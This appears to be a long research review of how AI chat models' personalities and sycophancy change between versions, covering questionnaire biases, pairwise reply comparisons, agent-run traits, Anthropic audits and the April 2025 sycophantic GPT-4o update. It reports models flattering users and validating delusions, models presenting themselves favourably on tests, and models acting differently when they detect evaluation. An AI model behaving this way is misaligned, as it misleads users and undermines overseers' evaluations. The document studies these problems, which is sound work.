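The batch effect cannot have produced most of Cadei and Internò's trend, because at least 27 of their 31 models received one question at a time. The prompt could still have affected some of those scores by leading models to recognize that they were being tested. Xingxuan Li and colleagues began each prompt for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not for the two older models, with a sentence saying that the model was taking a test. With that sentence, the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 had an SDB of 0.70. The same snapshot had an SDB of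 0.57 when Salecha and colleagues gave it single items without mentioning a test. The two groups used different questionnaires, so the match between 0.70 and the 20-item result may be a coincidence.

The two explanations also overlap. Neuroscience News' *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable* reports that approval training may itself teach models to give flattering answers to questionnaires.

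Replacing self-ratings with scenarios may not remove the problem. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) reports that models respond to cues about what is socially desirable even on TRAIT. Another approach is to measure the inflation directly. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), models with an assigned personality receive one instruction to answer honestly and another to make the best possible impression. Researchers could give both instructions to successive versions of one chat model. If the newer version's ordinary answers were closer to its best-impression answers, that would suggest a change in self-presentation. To find out whether the models also treated users differently, researchers would have to check whether traits measured in the models' ordinary output also correlate with release date.

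## Changes measured in what the models write and do

Models' output changes considerably between versions, often in ways that do not match their questionnaire scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised its users heavily, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly did. ChatGPT's default manner changed about twice as much over three versions as Claude's did over four. Newer models use less cooperative wording when they work as agents, although agreeableness had risen in the pooled questionnaire scores of earlier models. Across dozens of models, self-reported traits were almost unrelated to behaviour.

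### Comparing replies in pairs

*Feedback Forensics*, by Arduin Findeis and three colleagues, measures 40 traits of a model's replies, including length, formatting, friendliness and praise for the user. The researchers took 500 English prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' replies. They sent each prompt to ten Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models and paired every reply with GPT-4o's reply to the same prompt. For each trait, Gemini 2.5 Flash then picked the reply that showed it more, or judged that the two did not differ on it.

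The score for a trait is called its strength:

strength = kappa × relevance.

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one of the two replies. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, as in the retest studies, but here the researchers fixed chance agreement at 0.5. Kappa is therefore (p − 0.5)/0.5, where p is the tested model's share of the picks.

Suppose the judge finds one reply more complimentary in 150 of the 500 pairs, and picks the new model 125 times and GPT-4o 25 times. Then p is 125/150, or 0.833, kappa is 0.667 and relevance is 0.30, which gives a strength of 0.20. The formula reduces to the difference in picks divided by the number of pairs, which here is (125 − 25)/500 = 0.20. A positive score means the model displays the trait more often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o scores zero on every trait.

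Different habits can produce the same strength. If the judge picked a reply in every one of the 500 pairs, choosing the new model 300 times and GPT-4o 200 times, the result would also be 0.20. The judge does not record how much more complimentary a reply is. A version that adds a polite "good question" and one that calls the user a genius can win the same pairs and get the same score.

The reference model is a November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, so it stays the same for every comparison. The three ChatGPT models (GPT-5-Chat, GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat) have undated names, so it is less certain which versions the researchers tested. The GPT-5 alias that Kirgis and colleagues tested shows how much the model behind an undated name can change.

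### Which traits changed

The table gives the strength of six traits. Most of the 95% confidence intervals extend 0.03 to 0.08 either side of the score.

| Model | Longer replies | More bold and italics | Friendlier | Compliments the user | More enthusiastic | Ends with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.26 | −0.42 | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.09 | 0.11 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
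| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.04 | 0.32 | −0.09 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.09 | 0.34 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.85 | −0.50 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.14 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.3 | −0.58 | −0.43 | 0.14 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.38 | 0.65 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.15 |
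| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.10 |

(The step from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7 changes the size of the model as well as its generation.)

The three companies' models became more alike in how often they compliment the user. The companies' oldest models scored −0.07, 0.20 and 0.55, and their newest scored −0.01, 0.00 and 0.03. Almost all of this convergence came from two updates. Gemini's score fell by 0.58 between 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, and ChatGPT's fell by 0.30 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. All three companies' newest models scored close to GPT-4o's November 2024 level. Friendliness changed in a similar way, although GPT-5.3 regained much of what GPT-5.1 had lost.

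The model families diverged in reply length and formatting. GPT-5 used bold and italics about as heavily as Gemini, but GPT-5.1 used them much less than GPT-4o. Over four models, Claude moved the other way, from using less formatting than GPT-4o to using more. By the end, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer replies than GPT-4o, and GPT-5.3 wrote much shorter ones.

Votes on Chatbot Arena give companies little reason to make their models flatter users heavily. The researchers applied the same method to 10,000 comparisons from the summer of 2024, this time to measure which traits voters preferred. When one reply was more complimentary, voters chose it about 56.5% of the time. They chose the reply with more structured formatting 62% of the time, and far more pairs differed in formatting than in praise. Training on these votes would therefore be more likely to produce long, heavily formatted replies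 than flattering ones.

The test barely detects another kind of sycophancy, agreeing with a user who is wrong, because ordinary prompts rarely contain a false claim. All ten models scored between −0.02 and 0.01 on it. In the Chatbot Arena data, the judge could separate the replies on this trait in only 5% of pairs, and a trait's strength cannot exceed that share. If a new version had started agreeing with every false claim in a similar set of prompts, its score would have reached only about 0.05.

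### Was ChatGPT less stable than Claude and Gemini?

To compare the product lines, Findeis and colleagues took the largest difference on each trait between any two models in a line, then averaged these differences over the 40 traits. The average was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT changed more even though its three models were released closer together.

The 0.26 average leaves out the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5 because GPT-4o is older than all the other models. Including it would raise the average only to about 0.27, since GPT-4o falls between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 on most traits. Scores are measured relative to GPT-4o, so GPT-5's scores give the size of that step. Their absolute values average 0.12 over the 40 traits, compared with 0.25 for the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

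OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times after November 2024, so this test used an earlier version than the one GPT-5 replaced in ChatGPT. The result therefore does not show that ChatGPT's users experienced the first change as the smaller one.

A model that judges replies may favour its own company's models or interpret a trait in its own way, so the researchers repeated all the judgements with Claude Haiku 4.5. They measured how much the two judges' scores differed for the Gemini models and for the Claude models, then subtracted from each the average difference for the ChatGPT models, which neither judge's company makes. On average, each judge scored its own company's models slightly more favourably, by 0.025 for Gemini and 0.016 for Claude. The shifts for single traits were larger, typically about 0.1 and as high as 0.54.

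The two judges' scores for compliments agreed closely. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro, the score fell by 0.58 with the Gemini judge and 0.44 with the Claude judge. Their scores for politeness differed, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 0.47 with one judge and −0.22 with the other. Their scores for how casually GPT-5.1 writes also differed (0.03 and 0.63), so the researchers removed that trait from their main chart.

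The first row of the next table contains the published averages, and the other rows contain averages calculated the same way from the scores in the paper's appendix.

| Traits | Judge | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | Gemini | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| All 40 | Claude | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 8 format traits | Gemini | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 8 format traits | Claude | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
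| 10 tone traits | Gemini | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 10 tone traits | Claude | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

ChatGPT changed the most with either judge, about twice as much as Claude. ChatGPT's formatting was the least stable, and much of the gap comes from formatting and length, which the 40 traits partly count twice ("more verbose" and "more concise" are separate traits). In tone, which includes friendliness, politeness and enthusiasm, Gemini changed almost as much as ChatGPT when Gemini was the judge, but less than half as much when Claude was the judge.

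Checks against human readers were limited. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs of replies for ten traits. When the researchers and the Gemini judge both considered a trait relevant, they picked the same reply 88% of the time on average. The ten traits included politeness but not friendliness, empathy or compliments.

### A difference that users had already reported

This method's results match users' complaints most clearly for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta released the model's weights on 5 April 2025, while an experimental version with almost the same name was on Chatbot Arena. Some users reported that the two behaved differently and that the Arena version's replies were wordy and full of emojis.

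The Arena version was never available for download, but the website's operators had published some of its replies. Findeis and colleagues sent the same prompts to the public model and compared the two sets of replies. The Arena version scored 0.97 for longer replies, 0.95 for enthusiasm, and 0.92 for both friendliness and compliments. Since the maximum is 1, the judge found the Arena version more complimentary in at least 92% of all pairs.

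The users were right, and the difference was easy to notice. Gemini's drop in compliments between 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro was less than two-thirds as large. The comparison was also not blind, because the researchers knew about the complaints and had drawn on online discussions of models' personalities when choosing traits. But comparing saved replies has a practical advantage over questionnaires, because researchers can still do it after a model is no longer available to answer questions.

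Relying on a model's name is also risky, because versions that share a name can behave differently. Shirakashi and Contreras both found Llama 4 Maverick to be among the least agreeable models they tested, which would surprise a reader who knew only the Arena version.

### Traits from recordings of agents at work

Besides replying in chat, current models work as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps by running commands, searching or editing files. Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 recorded agent runs from 21 public benchmarks. They removed runs that were too short, incomplete or from unsuitable models, and kept at most 30 for each combination of model, type of task and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). This left 27,803 runs by 80 models.

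The researchers calculated 318 features for each run. To get 211 of them, they had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B label every step with the kinds of behaviour it contained, such as planning, reasoning or executing. These features measure how often each behaviour occurs, when it occurs and what follows it. The other 107 come from LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns, politeness and certainty. Tasks and harnesses also affect behaviour, so the researchers estimated their average effects and subtracted them.

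A feature then had to pass three filters before it could count as part of a model's character:

- **Stability within a task.** The researchers split each model's runs on a task into random halves and correlated the two sets of averages. If the correlation is r, the reliability of the full set is 2r/(1 + r), which had to reach 0.7. A correlation of 0.54 between the halves is enough. Of the 318 features, 179 passed.
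- **Consistency across tasks.** Models that scored high on one type of task had to score high on others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3. This left 118 features.
- **Differences between models.** At least 10% of the remaining variation had to lie between models rather than between runs of one model. This left 79 features.

The last threshold is low enough that a single run may be weak evidence about a model. Differences between models accounted for only 13% of the variation in the use of polite words, compared with 49% for "we". A user would need to see many runs to notice a difference in polite words.

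The researchers used factor analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together, to reduce the 79 features to six factors. They then named each factor based on the features in it.

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Correlation with release date |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step | +0.42 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before acting | −0.24 |
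| Talkative | Writes full sentences rather than terse notes | −0.36 |
| Responsible | Uses cooperative words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | −0.68 |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking in the first person, with words such as "Great" | −0.53 |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always" | −0.06 |

The name "Responsible" is misleading because the factor measures cooperative wording, and a model could score high on it while doing careless work. Models with higher scores tended to succeed at fewer tasks (a correlation of −0.31). The name "Talkative" is also misleading, because that factor does not measure how much a model writes.

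The labels behind the planful and deliberate factors are also weak. A person independently labelled 56 steps, and GPT-OSS-120B's labels matched theirs with a kappa of only 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. Both factors still reappeared when the researchers left out each type of task in turn, so GPT-OSS-120B's labels do capture a consistent difference between models, though it may not be one that a human reader would call planning. The other four factors come from word counts and do not have this problem.

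### Newer agents use less cooperative wording

Every correlation with release date is statistically significant except the one for the absolutist factor. The strongest is −0.68, for cooperative wording, where release date accounts for almost half of the variation between models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the trends arise because companies now train models for agent work, which rewards terse, planned execution over conversation, but they did not test this explanation.

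The paper's scores for individual models show the trend within each product line. A score of 0 is the average of the models in the analysis, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Model | Planful | Cooperative wording ("responsible") | Energetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.97 | 4.33 | −0.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | −0.96 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.13 | 0.84 | 1.09 |
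| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.13 | −0.18 | 1.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 1.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.98 | −1.30 | −0.79 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.73 | 3.23 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.10 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | −1.25 | 0.58 | −0.56 |
| GPT-5.1 | −2.65 | 0.95 | −1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.62 | 0.65 | −1.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.71 | −0.01 | −1.85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.86 | 0.93 | −2.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
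| Gemini 3 Pro | −1.20 | −0.27 | −0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.49 | −0.41 | 0.64 |

Claude's wording became less cooperative with almost every new version. OpenAI's cooperative wording fell sharply once, between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as GPT-4.1. Gemini's decline was small. The overall correlation therefore reflects a long decline at one company and a single drop at another, and two very high scores from mid-2024 strengthen it. OpenAI's models became steadily less energetic, while Claude Sonnet became more energetic up to Sonnet 4 and then much less energetic with Sonnet 4.6.

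The paper lists claude-opus-4-5 and claude-opus-4-5-20251101 as two models, but under Anthropic's naming system the first is almost certainly an alias for the second. The differences between their scores therefore give a rough idea of how much scores vary when the model stays the same. They differ by 0.66 for planful, 0.32 for cooperative wording and 0.70 for energetic. On the absolutist factor they differ by 3.04, which makes that factor useless for comparing versions. Gemini's changes in cooperative wording are no larger than the difference between the two Opus entries, but the changes from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 are much larger on all three factors in the table.

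Part of the trend may come from which text the recordings include. Zhao and colleagues counted all the text that an agent produced, including its reasoning, which is often not addressed to anyone. Such reasoning has little need for "please" or "thanks", and words that lower the cooperative score, such as "I" and "actually", are common in it. If recordings of newer models contain more reasoning, the score could fall even if the models address their users as before. Comparing only the messages meant for users would show whether the way models address them has changed.

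### Self-reports and agent behaviour

Zhao and colleagues also compared their factors with the models' Big Five scores on the BFI. They expected agreeableness to match cooperative wording, extraversion to match the energetic factor, and conscientiousness to match both the planful and deliberate factors.

None of these pairs was significantly correlated. Extraversion correlated with the energetic factor at 0.07, and conscientiousness with the planful factor at 0.12. Agreeableness correlated with cooperative wording at −0.20, the opposite of the expected direction. Across all 30 combinations of factor and trait, the average absolute correlation was 0.11, and no correlation remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They cite an estimate that self-reported traits and matching behaviour correlate at around 0.30 in people.

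The lack of significant results is by itself only weak evidence against a link. Judging from the published p-values, the comparison included about 65 models. With that many, a correlation would have to reach about 0.38 to remain significant after the correction, so even a link as strong as the one in people would probably have missed the threshold.

The average of 0.11 is more informative, because chance alone would produce an average of about 0.10 with 65 models if none of the factors were connected with any of the traits. As a whole, the BFI scores therefore contained almost no information about how the models behaved as agents. The results for individual pairs are less certain. The 95% interval for extraversion and energetic runs from about −0.18 to 0.31, which just includes the human figure. The interval for agreeableness and cooperative wording runs from −0.42 to 0.05, which excludes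 the human figure.

These correlations compare different models, so a questionnaire could still detect a change between versions of the same model. Only the update from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 has both questionnaire scores and measurements of what the models write and do. In Shirakashi's study, Claude's self-reported agreeableness fell by 14 points out of 100 and its extraversion by 8.

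In *Feedback Forensics*, Claude's replies became slightly warmer and livelier in the same update.

| Trait of the replies | Gemini judge: 3.7 Sonnet | Sonnet 4 | Claude judge: 3.7 Sonnet | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendlier | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.13 | 0.24 |
| More polite | −0.22 | −0.10 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| More empathetic | −0.09 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.11 |
| More enthusiastic | −0.08 | 0.03 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
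| Engages more actively with the user | −0.08 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.32 |

Both judges' scores rose on all five traits, so the questionnaire results would have been wrong about the direction in which Claude's manner changed for ordinary users. The averages suggest that Claude's questionnaire scores fell because it tended to give milder answers. If so, the mismatch is not surprising, because that tendency need not affect how Claude replies to requests.

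Cooperative wording in the agent recordings fell by 1.02 standard deviations in the same update, in line with the questionnaire. The energetic score rose by 0.41, no more than the difference between the two Opus 4.5 entries. Claude may have become friendlier in chat and more businesslike when working as an agent, which a single agreeableness score could not represent.

### Anthropic's comparisons of its own models

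Companies also test new models for sycophancy before releasing them. *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026) reports that all three Claude 4.5 models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on Anthropic's measure of how often a model flatters users or encourages their delusions. Only the comparison with Opus 4.5 is between successive versions of the same model. The percentages don't show the starting rate, so an 80% drop could be from 50 cases in 100 to 10, or from 5 to 1.

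In *Feedback Forensics*, the score for compliments hardly changed over roughly the same period, from −0.02 for Sonnet 4 to −0.05 for Sonnet 4.5. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, which covers encouraging delusions as well as flattery, because ordinary prompts seldom give a model the chance to encourage a delusion.

Anthropic also compares several generations of models in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) does this with an automated audit. According to a summary, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, the audit's charts cover warmth and drift in character, and Mythos Preview scored higher than the earlier models on benefit to the user and respect for the user's autonomy. Scores within one chart are comparable if every model faced the same scenarios and the same judge. Combining charts from different cards into a longer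 series would be risky for the same reason as combining scores from different questionnaires.

Newer Claude models are also more likely to treat an audit as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), compares figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2. Researchers examining that model's internal workings found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that it thought it was being tested and that this influenced what it did. The figure was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A newer model's lower sycophancy score could therefore partly reflect better behaviour when it thinks it is being tested, a problem that also affects questionnaires.

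Anthropic avoided that problem in a study of real conversations, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. It sampled 309,815 Claude.ai chats, covering 20 languages, in which people asked for something subjective. The chats were split equally among Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each reply expressed. The researchers then found four axes that summarise which values tend to occur together, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

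The table gives each model's average position in standard deviations. It has no number where the study gives only the direction of a lean. The dash means that the study describes no lean for Sonnet 4.6 on that axis.

| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Deference, 0.14 | Deference, 0.09 | Caution, 0.24 |
| Warmth or rigour | Warmth, 0.17 | Rigour, 0.10 | Rigour |
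| Depth or brevity | Brevity, 0.14 | Brevity, 0.08 | Depth, 0.23 |
| Candour or execution | – | Execution | Candour |

Between Opus 4.6 and its direct successor, Opus 4.7, Claude moved 0.33 standard deviations towards caution and 0.31 towards depth. Shifts of this size are hard to notice in a single chat. If positions on the caution axis are roughly normally distributed, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Opus 4.6 conversation about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if nothing had changed. A regular user could well notice the difference over hundreds of chats.

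Anthropic reports that people on Claude.ai had commented that Opus 4.7 hedges its answers more than other models, and that its own staff had described Opus 4.6 as brief and Sonnet 4.6 as warm. These comments suggest that the axes capture something people can perceive. However, the evidence comes from selected comments rather than a survey, and the four axes account for only 15% of the variation in the values that Claude expressed.

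Sonnet 4.6's warmth also seems to depend on what people use it for. It was the warmest of the three models in Anthropic's chats, but in Zhao and colleagues' agent runs it scored −1.30 for cooperative wording, below Opus 4.6 (−0.68) and Opus 4.7 (−1.23). Someone who asks Sonnet 4.6 for advice and a programmer who leaves it to fix code could give quite different but accurate accounts of its personality.

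## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them much more than the previous one. Users complained almost immediately, and OpenAI began withdrawing the version three days after it had reached everyone. OpenAI's pre-release checks had mostly looked good. There appears to be no published personality inventory or sycophancy score for this version, so almost everything known about it comes from users' examples, press reports and OpenAI's own account.

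### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI published two explanations of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement, appeared within days of the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May, giving a timeline and describing the review before launch.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
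| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as expected, and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

All users therefore had the new version for about three days. The system prompt patch reduced the sycophancy before OpenAI restored the earlier weights, so people who used ChatGPT that Monday may have seen milder sycophancy.

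OpenAI's release notes of 25 April mentioned better memory, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and subtle changes that made the model more proactive, but gave no indication that it would also be more sycophantic. OpenAI later admitted that the notes contained too little information and said it had expected the update to be minor.

By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness.

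Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that staff called the April version HH and the March version GG, and that OpenAI went back to GG. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

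*Personality and Persuasion*, a One Useful Thing essay written the following week, reported that GPT-4o had been growing more eager to flatter for some time and was already far more sycophantic than o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. In March, Altman and other company leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Comparing the March and April versions would therefore show only the last part of the change.

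### The suspected cause

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal matters because a response can score well on one and badly on another.

The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer training data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

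Changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. In a hypothetical example, the primary reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. A new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9, and counts for 30% of the total.

| Training setup | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs reward added at 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
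| As above, after another change raises the flattering reply's thumbs score to 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

If the only change is a reward based on users' thumbs ratings, the candid reply still scores higher than the flattering one. The other change might be better memory, which lets the model praise details of the user's life. Better memory would have no effect without the thumbs reward, but with both changes, training favours flattery.

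OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and did not publish the weights or an experiment that removed one change at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a similar but simpler finding, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Retraining the April version without the thumbs reward would test this explanation directly.

It is also unclear how new this use of feedback was. OpenAI described thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of teaching its models in its first statement, but presented the reward as an addition in its second report. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows OpenAI's releases closely, was surprised that the company had collected the data for a couple of years but seemed not to have used it this way before. Perhaps OpenAI had used the feedback only indirectly until April.

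Some users blamed the system prompt instead. One quoted what they said were GPT-4o's instructions, which told the model to adapt to the user's tone and match their "vibe". The Sunday patch showed that instructions could reduce the sycophancy, but that doesn't mean instructions had caused it.

### What the checks before launch showed

OpenAI reviews a candidate model in several ways before release. The table combines its account with what employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

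| Check | What it covers | Result for the April version |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including the tests of behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of many candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
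| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model feels to experienced staff who talk to it | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | – | None in the launch process |

The offline evaluations are the closest known thing to a personality measurement of this version. OpenAI has not disclosed what they contained, so they may not have resembled a personality inventory. Good results on them did not mean that the model's manner was acceptable.

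The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the model to earn users' approval and then judged it partly by the same kind of approval, so a model that had learned to flatter would probably pass.

The expert testers came closest to detecting the problem, but accounts differ on how close. OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had seemed off to the team because it was too prone to prolonging conversations and validating users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

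If the employees are right, OpenAI's staff had identified the fault before release, and the company overruled them. In OpenAI's version, the staff had only a vague unease, which would have been harder to act on. In both accounts, OpenAI chose the favourable user data over the testers' judgement, which it has called the wrong decision.

OpenAI could have had a sycophancy test. Its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. But sjadler (2025), who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what such a test would have shown. The question is reasonable, because a test made of factual questions could miss a model that praises bad business plans.

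### What users saw

Users complained right away. Fortune described a screenshot in which GPT-4o enthusiastically encouraged someone who felt like both a god and a prophet. Another user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the model replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI listed more serious faults than flattery, saying the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

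These examples show that the model could behave this way, but not how often it did. People post the most absurd replies, and a user's saved memories or custom instructions can affect what ChatGPT writes. After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, and it answered that no evidence supported the literal claim (CNN, 2025). Her question differed from the one in the screenshot, so the two replies are not a fair comparison of the versions.

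People in the A/B test liked a model that so many others hated. One possible explanation is that most users liked it too, and the complaints came from the most vocal of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users. Another is that flattery becomes obvious only through repetition. A person rating one reply may be pleased to read that their idea is excellent, but become suspicious after the model praises ten of their ideas, or after they see it praise strangers' ideas just as highly. OpenAI's first statement supports the second explanation, since the company concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

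An experiment with 1,500 participants also suggests that people do not want as much flattery as possible. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had participants make economic and social decisions, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's initial leaning. A prompt that made the chatbot more sycophantic widened this gap to 59 points. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

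That result conflicts with OpenAI's A/B test. But the experiment's participants had a decision to make, while many ChatGPT users are only chatting. The experiment also prompted the model to be sycophantic, whereas OpenAI had trained its model on what users liked, which may have produced a more appealing kind of sycophancy.

### How users recognise sycophancy

The most detailed evidence on how users detect sycophancy comes from later Reddit discussions. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched the ChatGPT forum with 73 keywords. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025, then read a selection closely to find common themes. The posts therefore discuss GPT-5 and the version of GPT-4o that remained after the rollback, and only occasionally the April update.

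Many users relied on stock phrases to detect sycophancy. Replies opened with "Perfect" or praised the question whatever its quality, and ended by offering further help. Others tested the model with something they already knew. One person running a startup deliberately suggested weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all.

Users also sent the same prompt to Claude, Gemini or an older version of ChatGPT and looked for criticism that the current ChatGPT had left out. Or they asked one question in several ways. If the answer changed to suit the wording, they concluded that the model was agreeing with them instead of assessing the facts.

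These methods are more like experiments than questionnaires, because users looked at the model's replies to real requests instead of asking it whether it was agreeable. They often had something to compare the replies with, such as a known flaw or another model's answer.

Users' memories are less reliable evidence of which version changed. One Reddit user, writing several months later, recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as overly agreeable, almost the reverse of the documented sequence. That person may have confused the dates or used ChatGPT in a way that the April update hardly affected.

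Users also disagreed about whether sycophancy was bad, which an average satisfaction score can hide. By a rough count based on word lists, 9.5% of the discussions contained expressions of serious concern about it, and 10.0% contained positive feelings about it or related behaviour. Some users described validation from ChatGPT as valuable support during illness or isolation, and many later objected when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o.

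### Why nobody has a score for the April version

It is unclear whether researchers could have tested the sycophantic April version through the API or only in ChatGPT itself. Programmers normally reached ChatGPT's current GPT-4o through the API alias chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI had introduced in August 2024. OpenAI stated in its March release note that that month's version was available under the alias, but its 25 April note does not mention the API, so the alias may never have pointed to the sycophantic version.

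In OpenAI's API, the name "gpt-4o" still pointed to the August 2024 snapshot well after ChatGPT had moved on, according to a reply in the developer forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*. A researcher who tested "gpt-4o" through the API on 26 April would have measured a model more than eight months old and could have reported no problem.

OpenAI also did not preserve the version for outside researchers, who could no longer test it once the rollback was complete. In March, the company had planned to release a dated API model with that month's improvements. Willison welcomed the plan because the alias tended to change without warning. But OpenAI's changelog records no such release in the following months, and its *ChatGPT-4o* page lists only the alias, which the company has since deprecated.

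A study was also unlikely to have tested this version by chance, because it was available for five days at most, from 24 to 28 April. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 every two weeks, and a study testing ChatGPT on that schedule would have had about a 36% chance of including the version. A study with one test date in the year would have had a chance of little more than 1%. The dated inventory scores for GPT-4o come from May and June 2024, almost a year before the update.

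Several sycophancy tests came close to measuring the update's effect. *Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025) presented a benchmark on 30 April in response to the episode. Its prompts contain pseudoscience, paranoia or other doubtful premises, and models score badly for going along with them. Thacker does not say which version of GPT-4o produced the results, and the rollback had finished by the publication date. Syco-bench measures, among other things, whether a model sides with the user and accepts delusional statements. It runs each model with and without the system prompt from its web interface. A similar design could have separated the effect of OpenAI's Sunday patch from that of the new weights.

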